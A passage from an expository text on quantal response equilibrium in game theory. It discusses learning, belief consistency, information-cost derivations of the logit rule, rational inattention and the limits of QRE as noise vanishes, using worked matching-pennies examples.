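One argument for mutual consistency is that players who repeat a game learn how others behave. In a QRE they have nothing more to learn, because what they observe matches what they expect. Suppose λ is 1 and Row begins by expecting r = 0.5. Row plays Top with probability 0.982. Column learns this and plays Right with probability 0.724. Row then plays Top with probability 0.853, Column plays Right with probability 0.670, and Row plays Top with probability 0.909. The swings shrink towards the QRE, though at higher precisions they need not.

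In stochastic fictitious play, a more gradual model of learning, each player responds noisily to the average of the opponent's past choices. If the averages settle, they must settle at a QRE, because otherwise the players' responses would keep changing them. Whether they settle depends on the game. In *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game is stable under every noisy best-response process exactly when rescaling the players' payoffs, and adding amounts that do not affect anyone's choices, can make the game zero-sum. In such games, play converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

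Matching pennies passes this test. We can multiply Column's payoffs by 5, then subtract 4 from Column's payoffs in the Top row, and subtract 11 from Row's payoffs under Left and 7 under Right. The two payoffs now sum to zero in every cell, and each player still ranks the actions the same way under any belief. Similar results hold for other learning rules and more players. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) restates a theorem by Leonardos and colleagues on smooth Q-learning, in which players update estimates of each action's payoff and choose noisily among the actions. Smooth Q-learning converges to the unique QRE in weighted zero-sum network games, and to a set of QRE in weighted potential games, where a single function captures everyone's incentives.

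That set may contain several equilibria, and learning will not lead to some of them. In the coordination game, suppose that people currently choose high effort 35% of the time, slightly more than in the middle QRE. Their noisy response is 38%, which is further from that equilibrium. If they start at 30%, their response is 27%, which is also further away. No one would therefore learn the beliefs in the middle QRE, even though they are as consistent as those in the other two.

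In other games learning doesn't settle at all. In 1999 Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch showed that stochastic fictitious play fails to converge in a three-player version of matching pennies. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows more generally that if a mixed Nash equilibrium lacks a property called uniform stability, play under some smooth response rules will not settle near it. In the paper's simulations of a game whose equilibrium is uniformly stable, less noise brings the resting point closer to Nash equilibrium but makes play cycle more on the way there.

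The learning argument is therefore strongest for experienced players in games like matching pennies, and offers little support when people play a game only once. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, suggest that models with inconsistent beliefs may be useful for one-shot games, and for games so complex that players' beliefs do not yet match actual behaviour.

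### Rational expectations and the number of parameters

Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts agree with the model that describes their behaviour. Haile and colleagues describe QRE as a model of error-prone decisions combined with this assumption. The parallel makes mutual consistency familiar to economists but doesn't show that it holds. Economists commonly defend rational expectations by arguing that people notice systematic forecasting errors because the errors cost them money. That defence is weaker for noisy players. Suppose Column plays Right with probability 0.687, but Row believes it is 0.5. Row then overestimates the advantage of Top, chooses it more often, and earns 3.78 on average instead of the 3.59 Row would earn with the correct belief. The false belief partly offsets Row's noise, and Row loses from it only if Column adjusts.

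Rational expectations also simplify estimation, because a researcher can use the observed choice frequencies as the players' beliefs and treat each player as facing an individual decision. Under logit, λ is then the log odds of choosing one action over the other, divided by the difference in their expected payoffs. If Row plays Top with frequency 0.894 and Column plays Right with frequency 0.687 in a large data set, λ is 2.13/2.13 = 1 for Row and 0.79/0.79 = 1 for Column.

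If beliefs are wrong, the same calculation gives a misleading λ. Suppose both players have λ = 1 and Column has correct beliefs, but Row expects r = 0.5. Row then plays Top with probability 0.982, and Column plays Right with probability 0.724. A researcher who assumes that Row's belief is correct computes a payoff gap of 1.76 and infers that Row's λ is 4/1.76 ≈ 2.3. The researcher cannot tell from choices in a single game whether Row has a mistaken belief or is unusually precise.

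Mutual consistency also limits the number of free parameters. If λ is 1 and beliefs are unrestricted, Top can have any probability from 0.269 to 0.9999 and Right any probability from 0.269 to 0.731, which covers about a third of all possible outcomes. Requiring correct beliefs reduces this range to a single point. If λ is estimated rather than fixed, the possible outcomes form a curve, and λ is the only parameter to fit.

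This is a good reason to restrict beliefs somehow, but other restrictions need just as few parameters. A level-k model, for example, fixes each player's beliefs by a rule. Mutual consistency also doesn't guarantee a single parameter. Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that a logit QRE with one λ for both players failed to fit their matching pennies data, and proposed a separate λ for each. Rogers and colleagues let λ vary from person to person. In the version of their model that keeps beliefs correct, players know how λ is distributed in the population but not the λ of the person they face, so researchers have to estimate the parameters of that distribution.

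### QRE as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium

If the payoff disturbances are real tastes, players maximise perfectly, and correct beliefs become part of a standard equilibrium concept. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for games in which players have private information. Each player's strategy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the player might privately know, and each rule must be a best response to the others' rules. Haile and colleagues list what has to hold for a QRE to be an equilibrium of this kind. Disturbances must be independent between players, each player must observe only their own, and the payoff table and the distribution of the disturbances must be common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

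At λ = 1, Row plays Top unless Bottom's disturbance exceeds Top's by more than 2.13, and Column plays Right unless Left's disturbance exceeds Right's by more than 0.79. Row follows its rule exactly, but Column cannot see Row's disturbances and knows only that they lead Row to play Top with probability 0.894. Row plays Bottom only when it prefers Bottom on that occasion. The two players' disturbances must be independent, because otherwise Row's own disturbances would carry information about Column's, and a single probability r could not describe what Row expects.

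This interpretation answers the objection that QRE combines careless choices with flawless beliefs, since it treats no player as careless. It doesn't explain how players come to know each other's rules; Bayesian Nash equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, assumes that they do. It is less suitable when one subject plays the same game for money thirty times and keeps switching between actions, because the subject's tastes would have to change from round to round. It also covers only structural QRE, the version that derives choice probabilities from additive disturbances, so it leaves out the Luce rule, as Goeree and colleagues note.

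### What the players must know

If Row has seen how Column plays, Row needs only one number, r = 0.687, to respond as QRE requires. To work out r without having seen Column play, Row must know both Column's payoffs and Column's λ. If Row knows the payoffs but assumes that Column never errs, Row will expect r = 0.9 and play Top half the time. Since Column is responding to t, Row must also know what Column believes about Row's payoffs and λ, what Column thinks Row believes about Column's, and so on. Evans and Prokopenko discuss this regress and model players who stop partway when they run out of capacity to process information, whereas a QRE player behaves as if the regress had been followed to its end.

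Goeree and Louis argue that this makes the equilibrium assumption "far more demanding" in QRE than in Nash equilibrium. Their example is a game in which each player has one action that is better whatever the other does:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Down** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

A best-responding Row plays Down and a best-responding Column plays Right, whatever they believe about each other. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, Row plays Up with probability 0.241 and Column plays Left with probability 0.075, and each probability depends on the other. If Row believed that Column would play Left with probability 0.2, Row would play Up with probability 0.198, and the equilibrium conditions would no longer hold. The equations have no closed-form solution, so even a fully rational player could solve them only approximately. Goeree and Louis find it inconsistent to assume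 that players who make mistakes can do this. They add that QRE requires all players to hold identical beliefs about any given player, even if their own precisions differ. When they asked laboratory subjects for their beliefs in matching pennies games, the answers varied from person to person and did not match how people played.

But the comparison with Nash equilibrium depends on the game. In matching pennies, the Nash equilibrium requires Row to believe that r is exactly 0.9, since at 0.89 a best-responding Row always plays Top. A logit Row who believes r is 0.70 when it is actually 0.687 plays Top with probability 0.881 instead of 0.894. Almost any error in beliefs violates the QRE conditions, but a small error changes behaviour only slightly. The objection about solving equations is also weak if players learn the probabilities from experience.

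### Can players reason their way to a QRE?

Without experience, players would have to deduce the probabilities. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, examine how much players can deduce. They treat each player as a population whose members have different tastes. They assume that the distribution of tastes is common knowledge, perhaps from published statistics, and that it is also common knowledge that everyone maximises utility given their own tastes. They do not assume that anyone's beliefs about behaviour are correct. Behaviour consistent with these assumptions is called rationalizable.

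Their method rules out probabilities in rounds. In our game at λ = 1, even the most extreme beliefs about Row keep the probability of Right between 0.269 and 0.731. Row can work this out, and so plays Top with probability between 0.844 and 0.998. Column can work that out in turn, and the ranges keep shrinking:

| Round | Probability of Right | Probability of Top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.844 to 0.998 |
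| 2 | 0.666 to 0.730 | 0.845 to 0.912 |
| 3 | 0.666 to 0.695 | 0.886 to 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.684 to 0.695 | 0.886 to 0.897 |

If the process continues indefinitely, only the QRE remains. In this case, mutual consistency follows from the players' reasoning, so we do not need to assume it separately.

At λ = 5, the same reasoning allows Right any probability between 0.007 and 0.993 and Top any probability between 0.009 and almost 1, although the game still has only one QRE, with Top at about 0.70 and Right at about 0.88. Liu and Maccheroni find that such reasoning also rules out very little at λ = 5 in a similar matching pennies game. Very noisy players are easy to predict because their beliefs hardly affect what they do, but precise players react strongly to their beliefs, so an opponent who doesn't know those beliefs can rule out very little. The knowledge that QRE assumes is therefore hardest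 to reach by reasoning when players are nearly rational.

Liu and Maccheroni prove that every structural QRE is rationalizable in this sense, but that the reverse holds only in special cases. For games with two players and two actions each, they give a condition on the payoffs under which players' reasoning raises the lower bound on each action's probability to the lowest probability the action has in any QRE. If the condition holds and the QRE is unique, it is the only rationalizable outcome, whatever the distribution of tastes. Coordination games satisfy the condition, as do many games that players can solve by eliminating inferior actions, but matching pennies never does. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so the process can still succeed at λ = 1. Games with more players or more actions generally fail the condition, and rationalizable behaviour in them usually includes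 much that is not a QRE. In those games, players who know each other's payoffs and the distribution of the disturbances still need another source of correct beliefs, such as experience.

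## Noise as a cost of processing information

The logit rule follows from payoff disturbances with an extreme-value distribution, but it also has a derivation without disturbances. In this second derivation, the player has a default way of choosing and incurs a cost for departing from it, so the player departs only as far as the gain in expected payoff is worth the cost.

### From a processing cost to choice probabilities

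Write U(a) for the expected payoff of action a. Let p(a) be the probability of choosing a before giving the decision any thought, known as the prior, and let f(a) be the probability after thinking. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far f has moved from p:

D(f, p) = Σ f(a) log(f(a) / p(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if f and p are identical and positive otherwise. For a player with two actions and a prior of one half on each, raising one action's probability to 0.6 gives a divergence of only 0.02, while choosing it for certain gives log 2, or 0.69. If the action's prior is 0.2, choosing it for certain gives log 5, or 1.61.

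The player chooses f to maximise expected payoff minus a processing cost:

Σ f(a)U(a) − (1/β) D(f, p).

Each unit of divergence carries a penalty of 1/β, so the penalty for processing a given amount of information is smaller when β is high. Evans and Prokopenko take this objective from Ortega and Braun, who treat it as a counterpart of free energy in physics.

To solve the problem, define

f*(a) = p(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(a) exp(βU(a)).

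Taking logarithms gives βU(a) = log f*(a) − log p(a) + log Z. If we substitute this for U(a) in the objective, the terms in log p(a) cancel and the objective becomes

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(f, f*).

The first term does not depend on f. The second is zero when f equals f* and negative otherwise, so f* is the unique best choice, and (1/β) log Z is the player's maximum payoff net of the processing cost.

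Suppose the payoffs are 1 and 0, β is 1 and the prior is uniform, meaning that it gives both actions the same probability. The better action then has probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. Other probabilities give the player less:

| Probability of the better action | Expected payoff | Processing cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
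| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

If the prior gives the better action a probability of 0.2, the solution is 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8) = 0.405. Thinking doubles the probability of the better action, but the player still chooses the worse one most of the time. This violates monotonicity, one of the axioms of regular QRE.

### A uniform prior gives logit QRE

With K actions and a uniform prior, every p(a) equals 1/K and cancels from the formula, leaving the logit rule with β = λ. In a game, U(a) depends on what the other players do, and mutual consistency requires each player to calculate it from the others' actual choice probabilities. Together, the logit rule and this requirement define logit QRE.

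A logit QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each player's payoff is the original payoff minus the processing cost. *Entropic penalties in finite games* (2005) uses a similar modification to replace the conditions for Nash equilibrium with smooth equations that are easier to solve. In the matching pennies game at λ = 1, Row plays Top with probability 0.894 and has a processing cost of 0.35. Always playing Top would raise Row's expected payoff by 0.23 but the processing cost by 0.34, so Row does better by making some mistakes.

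Deriving logit from an information cost avoids assuming that disturbances have an extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, note that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for that assumption. But the derivation assumes a Kullback-Leibler cost instead, and a different cost gives a different rule. Flynn and Sastry (2020), in *Strategic Mistakes*, study costs that sum a convex function φ of each action's probability. At the optimum, the payoff difference between two actions equals the difference between the slopes of φ at their probabilities. If φ(f) is (1/λ) f log f, this condition gives logit. If φ is quadratic, probabilities change linearly with payoffs, as in Rosenthal's rule, and bad enough actions have probability zero.

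### What the uniform prior commits one to

A uniform prior means that a player who gives a decision no thought chooses each listed action equally often. The prior concerns only the player's own actions, and QRE does not assume that players expect others to choose evenly. For example, Row has a uniform prior over Top and Bottom but knows that Column plays Right with probability 0.687.

One objection to logit is that its choice probabilities depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose two actions have equal payoffs, so that each has probability 1/2. If the modeller lists the first action twice, logit gives each of the three entries probability 1/3, which raises the first action's total probability to 2/3. Gerard Debreu raised this objection, later known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem, in 1960. A traveller who is indifferent between a bus and a train should not take the bus more often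 because the company has painted half its buses a different colour.

In a game, the duplicate also changes what the opponent does. Suppose Row has two buttons for Top in matching pennies at λ = 1. The total probability of Top rises from 0.894 to 0.934, and Column responds by raising the probability of Right from 0.687 to 0.704, but the Nash equilibrium does not change.

A prior of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 undoes the effect. The two copies of the first action split its original prior, and the formula multiplies both halves by the same factor because the copies have the same payoff. Their total probability is therefore the same as without the duplicate, whatever the payoffs are. However, the modeller has to recognise the duplicates, which is harder when they are not exact. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) keeps the disturbances but changes players' beliefs about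 them. Players know the distribution of each action's disturbance but not how the disturbances depend on one another, and they assume the dependence that maximises the expected value of the highest payoff plus disturbance. In simulations, this model can reproduce the effects of duplicates that standard logit models miss.

Another problem with allowing any prior is that a suitable one can produce any behaviour. In the earlier example, a prior of 0.039 on the better action makes it occur only 10% of the time. In general, a prior proportional to f(a)exp(−βU(a)) yields the probabilities f(a), provided they are all positive. Haile and colleagues showed that a researcher who picks the disturbances can fit any behaviour in a single game, and one who picks the prior after seeing the data has as much freedom. A good fit is therefore informative only if the prior comes from a source other than the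 data being fitted.

### A prior taken from players' movements

Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, estimated priors from players' starting positions. Two players sat side by side, and each pushed a robotic handle forward to touch a target bar. The handles resisted with a force that depended on both players' sideways positions, so players felt their payoffs as resistance rather than reading them in a table. The two ends of each player's sideways range corresponded to cooperating and defecting, with a continuum of actions in between.

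The forces followed three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in each of which mutual defection was the only Nash equilibrium. Player 2 faced the same forces in all three versions. Player 1's penalty for departing from the equilibrium was larger in one asymmetric version and smaller in the other than in the symmetric version. Pairs played in blocks of 40 trials with the same forces, and the main analysis used the last 30 trials of each block. The reported degrees of freedom imply eight pairs.

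Nash equilibrium predicts the same behaviour in all three versions. QRE predicts that player 1 will defect more often when departing from equilibrium means a larger loss, and that player 2 will behave the same in all three. The data agreed with QRE. Player 1's frequency of defecting differed across the versions (F = 21.67, p < 0.001), and the researchers detected no difference for player 2 (F = 0.48, p > 0.1). The fitted precisions were 2.14 for player 1 and 3.04 for player 2.

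With a uniform prior, the model did not fit one feature of the data. It predicted frequent play right beside the Nash equilibrium, at the edge of the workspace, where player 1's choices in fact became much rarer. Lindig-León and colleagues then estimated priors from the players' initial positions in the first trials of each block. Player 1 had mostly started near the centre and seldom in the corners, while player 2's starting positions were spread more evenly. Including these priors improved the fit significantly.

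Estimating the prior from starting positions leaves much less freedom than choosing it to fit the final choices. But the prior is still not fully separate from those choices. In more than 77% of trials, players finished within 1.6 cm of where they had started, a tenth of the workspace, so the estimated prior is close to a record of their first choices in each block. That is a sensible measure of a default, but players may also have avoided the edge because it was awkward to reach, and any lasting discomfort would belong in the payoffs, not the prior. The experiment is also a better test of noisy response than of correct beliefs, because defecting is the better action in a prisoner's dilemma whatever a player expects the other to do.

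### Control costs

Game theorists had earlier studied the effort of avoiding mistakes as control costs. Van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, analysed games in which players must incur a higher cost to make fewer mistakes. Stahl (1990), in *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria*, made the cost proportional to the reduction in entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one action is chosen with certainty and log K when K actions are equally likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform prior equals log K minus the entropy of the choice, so with this prior the processing cost is also a cost of reducing entropy.

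Stahl used the cost to select among Nash equilibria. In his modified game, each player chooses a strategy and a distribution of errors, which has a small weight ε. The equilibria that survive as ε goes to zero contain no errors and always satisfy Selten's trembling-hand criterion.

In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) modeled a decision maker who can aim for any outcome, but for whom avoiding mistakes in carrying it out takes effort. The decision maker subtracts the disutility of this effort from the payoff. Mattsson and Weibull derived a family of choice rules that includes logit from axioms about the disutility, and they proposed it as a foundation for quantal response models in games.

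The processing-cost model also differs from payoff disturbances in how it values additional options. Suppose a player has 100 buttons that each give a payoff of 5, and λ is 1. With independent extreme-value disturbances, the highest sum of payoff and disturbance is on average log 100, or about 4.6, higher than with a single button. If the disturbances are real tastes, the extra buttons make the player better off. With a processing cost and a uniform prior, the player chooses each button with equal probability, incurs no processing cost and gets 5, just as with one button. Mattsson and Weibull describe this as normalising utility for the number of alternatives. Both models give the same choice probabilities, so we cannot determine from choices alone which valuation is right.

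### Rational inattention and a chosen prior

In the models so far, the prior is given. Rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in macroeconomics, makes it part of the player's decision. In Matějka and McKay's version, a decision maker does not know the actions' payoffs but has beliefs about them and can investigate before choosing. The cost of investigating is proportional to the expected reduction in the entropy of those beliefs. One justification for this measure is that the decision maker learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each at a cost, and the expected number of questions is roughly proportional to the entropy reduction.

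Matějka and McKay prove that the probability of choosing action a when the actual payoffs are v is

p(a) exp(βv(a)) / Σ p(b) exp(βv(b)),

where 1/β is the price of information and the sum runs over all actions b. This is the same formula as before, except that p(a) is now the overall probability of choosing a, averaged over all the payoffs the decision maker might face. For any given payoffs, the decision maker gets (1/β) log Z after costs, and the best p is the one that makes the average of this amount as high as possible. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes the result as a logit model in which each action's payoff is shifted by the logarithm of its overall probability.

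For example, suppose that one of two actions pays 1 and the other pays 0, and that β is 1. If each action is equally likely to be better, the best p is 1/2 for both, and the formula reduces to ordinary logit. If the first action is better with probability 0.6, its best p is 0.716. The decision maker then chooses it 87% of the time when it is better and 48% of the time when it is worse. If the first action is better with probability 0.731 or more, investigating is not worth the cost, and the decision maker always chooses the first action.

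More generally, Matějka and McKay show that ordinary logit results whenever nothing distinguishes the actions before the investigation starts. This justifies the uniform prior in such cases, but someone who knows from experience that one kind of action usually yields a higher payoff would have no reason to start from it.

A rationally inattentive traveller also treats two buses that are known to be identical as one option. If the buses can differ, the traveller's choice depends on how their speeds are related. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, the train has a payoff of 1/2 and each bus has a payoff of 1 or 0 with equal probability. If both buses always have the same payoff, the traveller takes a bus half the time. If one is fast exactly when the other is slow, the traveller never takes the train and investigates only which bus is fast. When information is costly, the traveller can ignore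 the train even if it has some chance of being the best option.

Under rational inattention, adding an action can also make an existing action more likely, which disturbances cannot do. Another of Matějka and McKay's examples has two possible states of the world. Action 1 yields 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, while action 2 yields 1/2 in both. If β is 1 and the first state has probability 0.7, the decision maker does not investigate and always chooses action 2. Suppose a third action is added that yields 5 in the first state and −5 in the second. Finding out the state is now worthwhile, and if it turns out to be the second, action 1 is the best choice. The probability of action 1 across both states rises from zero to 0.30.

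If the distribution of payoff disturbances stays the same, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Haile and colleagues therefore proposed testing QRE by removing an action. If a remaining action then became less likely, that would be evidence against such disturbances, but we could expect the same result from a player who gives up some payoff to get information.

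Rational inattention does not fit QRE perfectly, because a player who knows the payoff table and has correct beliefs can already calculate expected payoffs and has nothing left to investigate. The approach makes more sense for someone who meets many different games and has to find out each time what kind of game it is. Flynn and Sastry instead assume that players know the state of the world and struggle only to work out or carry out the right action. With an entropy cost, their model generates the same choice patterns as QRE, though in games with a continuum of players.

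They also compare this entropy cost with the rational inattention cost in a game where players want to match both an unknown state and the average action. The entropy-cost model has one equilibrium, while the rational inattention model can have several, because its cost is lower for actions a player already chooses often, and which actions those are depends on what everyone else does. Making the prior a choice answers Debreu's objection but can make a game's prediction less definite.

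### Does λ measure a real cost?

A fitted λ does not show that players face a processing cost, because disturbances give the same logit probabilities. So does a third derivation, which states no motive for the players. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) starts from an observer who knows only a player's average payoff and picks the highest-entropy choice probabilities that would produce it. In this derivation, λ is the number that reproduces the average payoff. According to the paper, researchers have typically used logit QRE, with wide success, as an ad hoc model with few parameters.

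The cost interpretation also implies that λ should change when thinking becomes easier or harder. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, tested a related prediction in a pointing task. They varied how long subjects had to plan a movement and how likely each target was. Movements were generally less precise when planning time was short, and they were more precise towards likely targets. Subjects came close to the best performance possible under the model's limit on processing. This supports the idea that processing capacity is limited, but the subjects were acting alone, so the experiment does not show that noise in games comes from the same limit.

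If information has a constant price, players should make fewer mistakes when stakes are high, because doubling all payoffs has the same effect as halving the price, as Matějka and McKay point out. They contrast this with a decision maker who has a fixed capacity to process information. Doubling all payoffs then leaves the best use of that capacity unchanged, so λ falls by half and mistakes are as common as before. Laury and Holt's subjects, whose choices were no less variable at high stakes, seem closer to the fixed-capacity version. But if each decision has its own fixed capacity, the size of the payoff gap no longer affects how often players make mistakes. With two actions and a uniform prior, a capacity of 0.111 always gives the better action a probability of 0.731, whether the gap is 0.1 or 100. The model would keep QRE's central feature, that mistakes are rarer when they forfeit more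 payoff, only if players shared one capacity among several decisions and used more of it on the important ones.

Even if the cost is real, the formula does not identify its source. Evans and Prokopenko see this as an advantage because a modeller can include limits on thinking without specifying their psychological cause, though they cite Sims's remark that psychologists may find this unsatisfying. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) try to be more specific. They model people who weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of avoiding errors, like a traveller who checks a suitcase more carefully before a long trip. They also give a neural implementation alongside this information-processing model.

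A neural mechanism would also help answer the objection that finding the optimal trade-off between payoff and processing cost is harder than picking the better of two actions, so a player who could do it should not need to make mistakes. The model is more believable as a description of the behaviour that a simpler process settles into. For the prisoner's dilemma experiment, for instance, Lindig-León and colleagues simulated learners who update estimates of each action's value and choose noisily. These learners reproduced the shift in player 1's behaviour without solving any optimisation problem.

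### Players who choose their own precision

In the processing-cost model, players choose their probabilities but take the precision λ as given. Friedman (2020), in *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium*, lets them choose λ too. Each player first chooses a λ, at a cost, taking the other players' eventual behaviour as given. Everyone then plays the logit QRE with those precisions. Ordinary logit QRE is a limiting case of this model for a suitable sequence of cost functions.

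λ might therefore differ between players in the same game. In matching pennies with λ = 1 for both, a small increase in precision raises Row's expected payoff at a rate of 0.43 per unit of λ, but Column's at only 0.13, because Column has less at stake. If both face the same cost of precision, at least one will want to change their λ. Assuming a common λ is then a simplification, accurate only in symmetric games or by coincidence.

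Gressani (2015), in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, also has players weigh the costs and benefits of precision, but they must estimate their opponent's λ. He wanted to explain experiments in which fitted precision does not rise steadily as players repeat a game. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), precision has no explicit cost and stops rising where further increases would make learning unstable.

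These models replace an unexplained λ with an unexplained cost function, so they add content only if that function stays the same across games. They also assume that players choose their precision well. In a coordination experiment where subjects could buy more precise signals, Szkup and Trevino found that about a third bought the equilibrium amount of information, a third bought more and a third bought less, and these differences persisted. Signal precision is not the same as λ, but if people differ this much when precision has a visible price, they may well differ at least as much when it takes effort instead of money.

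## What happens when noise vanishes or takes over

Whether λ reflects payoff disturbances or a processing cost, it can take any value from zero to infinity. At zero, payoffs have no effect on play. As λ grows without bound, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, though not always steadily. In games with several Nash equilibria, it matters which one play approaches.

### Pure noise

At λ = 0, exp(λv) equals 1 for any payoff v, so a player with K actions chooses each with probability 1/K. This holds whatever the player believes about the others, so uniform play is the only QRE. In matching pennies with a prize of 10, both players then play each action half the time, and Row earns 3.5 on average, compared with 1.9 in the Nash equilibrium.

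The QRE is also unique when λ is positive but small. Zhang (2012) proves this in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* for a wide class of response functions. Very noisy players hardly react to one another, so the responses to two different lists of choice probabilities are closer together than the lists themselves. The two lists therefore cannot both equal the responses to them, as equilibria must. In the two-player coordination game where high effort costs 0.4, for example, raising the expected probability of high effort by 0.01 raises the probability of choosing it in response by at most 0.01 × λ/4. There can therefore be only one symmetric QRE when λ is below 4.

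### Why the limits are Nash equilibria

Under logit, the probabilities of player i's actions j and k have the ratio

p_ij / p_ik = exp(−λ(v_ik − v_ij)).

Take a sequence of logit QRE in which λ grows without bound and the probabilities converge to some p*. Suppose p* is not a Nash equilibrium.

1. Some player i then gives action j a positive probability in p*, although another action k has an expected payoff higher by some amount d.
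2. Expected payoffs change continuously with the choice probabilities, so the gap between k and j is at least d/2 in every QRE close enough to p*.
3. In those QRE the ratio is at most exp(−λd/2), which goes to zero. The probability of j therefore goes to zero too, which contradicts step 1.

So every limit of logit QRE is a Nash equilibrium. At least one limit always exists, because any sequence of probabilities has a subsequence that converges.

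The proof requires the probability of inferior actions to approach zero as λ grows, and the four axioms of regular QRE do not guarantee that. Zhang's counterexample is a player who follows the logit rule half the time and chooses uniformly otherwise. This rule satisfies all four axioms, but with two actions it never gives either action a probability above 0.75. In matching pennies, Column then cannot play Right 90% of the time, so Row always prefers Top, and the probabilities of Top and Right both converge to 0.75. Zhang therefore adds an axiom, cumulativity, which requires the probability of a worse action to vanish relative to that of a better one as λ goes to infinity.

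### The path in matching pennies

Matching pennies has one QRE at each λ and one Nash equilibrium, so there is only one path to follow:

| λ | Probability of Top | Probability of Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.687 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.896 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.900 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Row's probability of playing Top starts at its Nash value by coincidence. At uniform play, Top is worth 4 more than Bottom to Row, while Column's two actions are worth the same, so a little precision moves Row towards Top and barely moves Column. Column has a reason to prefer Right only once Row favours Top, and Column's shift to Right then reduces Row's advantage from Top. The probability of Top peaks at about 0.896 near λ = 1.15, then falls back to its Nash value.

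Less noise can thus take play further from Nash equilibrium. If we plot the two probabilities as a point in a square, its distance from the Nash point rises from 0.40 at λ = 0 to about 0.46 near λ = 0.6, then starts to fall. We also cannot infer λ from Row's choices alone, because Row plays Top with probability 0.70 at both λ = 0.22 and λ = 5. Only Column's choices distinguish the two cases, since Column plays Right with probability 0.52 in the first and 0.88 in the second.

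Friedman and Mauersberger show how to find some points on such paths exactly. If Top and Right each have probability 5/6, both players face a payoff gap of 2/3, so the same precision, λ = log 5 ÷ (2/3) ≈ 2.41, produces both probabilities. The path also passes through this point, at a different λ, with probit or any other disturbances that are i.i.d. across players and actions.

Play converges slowly once λ is large. Column plays Right nine times as often as Left only if λ(2t − 1) equals log 9, or about 2.2, where t is the probability that Row plays Top. So t must exceed one half by about 1.1/λ, and bringing it ten times closer to one half takes ten times the precision. The payoff gaps shrink as λ grows, so two actions can both keep a positive probability in the limit.

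McKelvey and Palfrey expected players to estimate payoffs more precisely as they gained experience, so λ would rise over repeated play and the players would move along the path. In matching pennies, early experience would then move Row away from the Nash equilibrium. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* argues that rising precision can also destabilise learning. If Row and Column take turns responding to each other, small departures from the QRE already grow at λ = 2, so these players would not follow the path to its end.

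### Nash equilibria that are not limits

Every limit of QRE as λ → ∞ is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not limits. Yi (1999) notes in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* that all strict equilibria are. In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by switching to any other action, so a logit player with large λ almost always chooses the equilibrium action when the others play close to the equilibrium. For large λ, the response map therefore sends a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem that neighbourhood contains a QRE.

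Nash equilibria that are not strict may not be limits of quantal response equilibria as noise vanishes. In Selten's entry game, let e be the probability of entry and f the probability that the incumbent plans to fight. The entrant expects 3(1 − f) from entering and gets 2 from staying out, so staying out forms a Nash equilibrium with any f of at least 1/3. The incumbent's expected gain from planning to acquiesce rather than fight is e.

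Only two of these equilibria, those with f = 1/2 and f = 1/3, are limits of logit QRE. If f stays above 1/3, entry becomes exponentially rare, and the incumbent's expected loss from planning to fight shrinks faster than λ grows. The incumbent is then almost indifferent even at high precision, so f tends to 1/2. At λ = 20, entry occurs about once in 22,000 plays and f is 0.4998. In the limit with f = 1/3, the entrant is nearly indifferent and the entry probability e falls only as fast as (log 2)/λ. At that rate, the incumbent still expects to lose enough from fighting that it acquiesces twice as often as it fights.

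In this game, Selten's trembling-hand perfection excludes any plan to fight, so it excludes the limit with f = 1/2. A limit of logit QRE therefore need not be trembling-hand perfect.

The limits of Stahl's entropy-cost model, by contrast, always pass Selten's test because his players choose without noise, except for errors with a small weight ε. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) adapts QRE to games with successive moves. In this version, called agent QRE, the incumbent compares its actions as if entry had already occurred, so its threat to fight disappears in the limit.

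The conflict with Selten's test depends on a tie in the incumbent's payoffs, which are 2 under either plan if the entrant stays out. Such ties almost never occur when payoffs are drawn at random, but they occur routinely in games where players move in turn, because a plan for a situation that never arises doesn't affect payoffs.

### The principal branch

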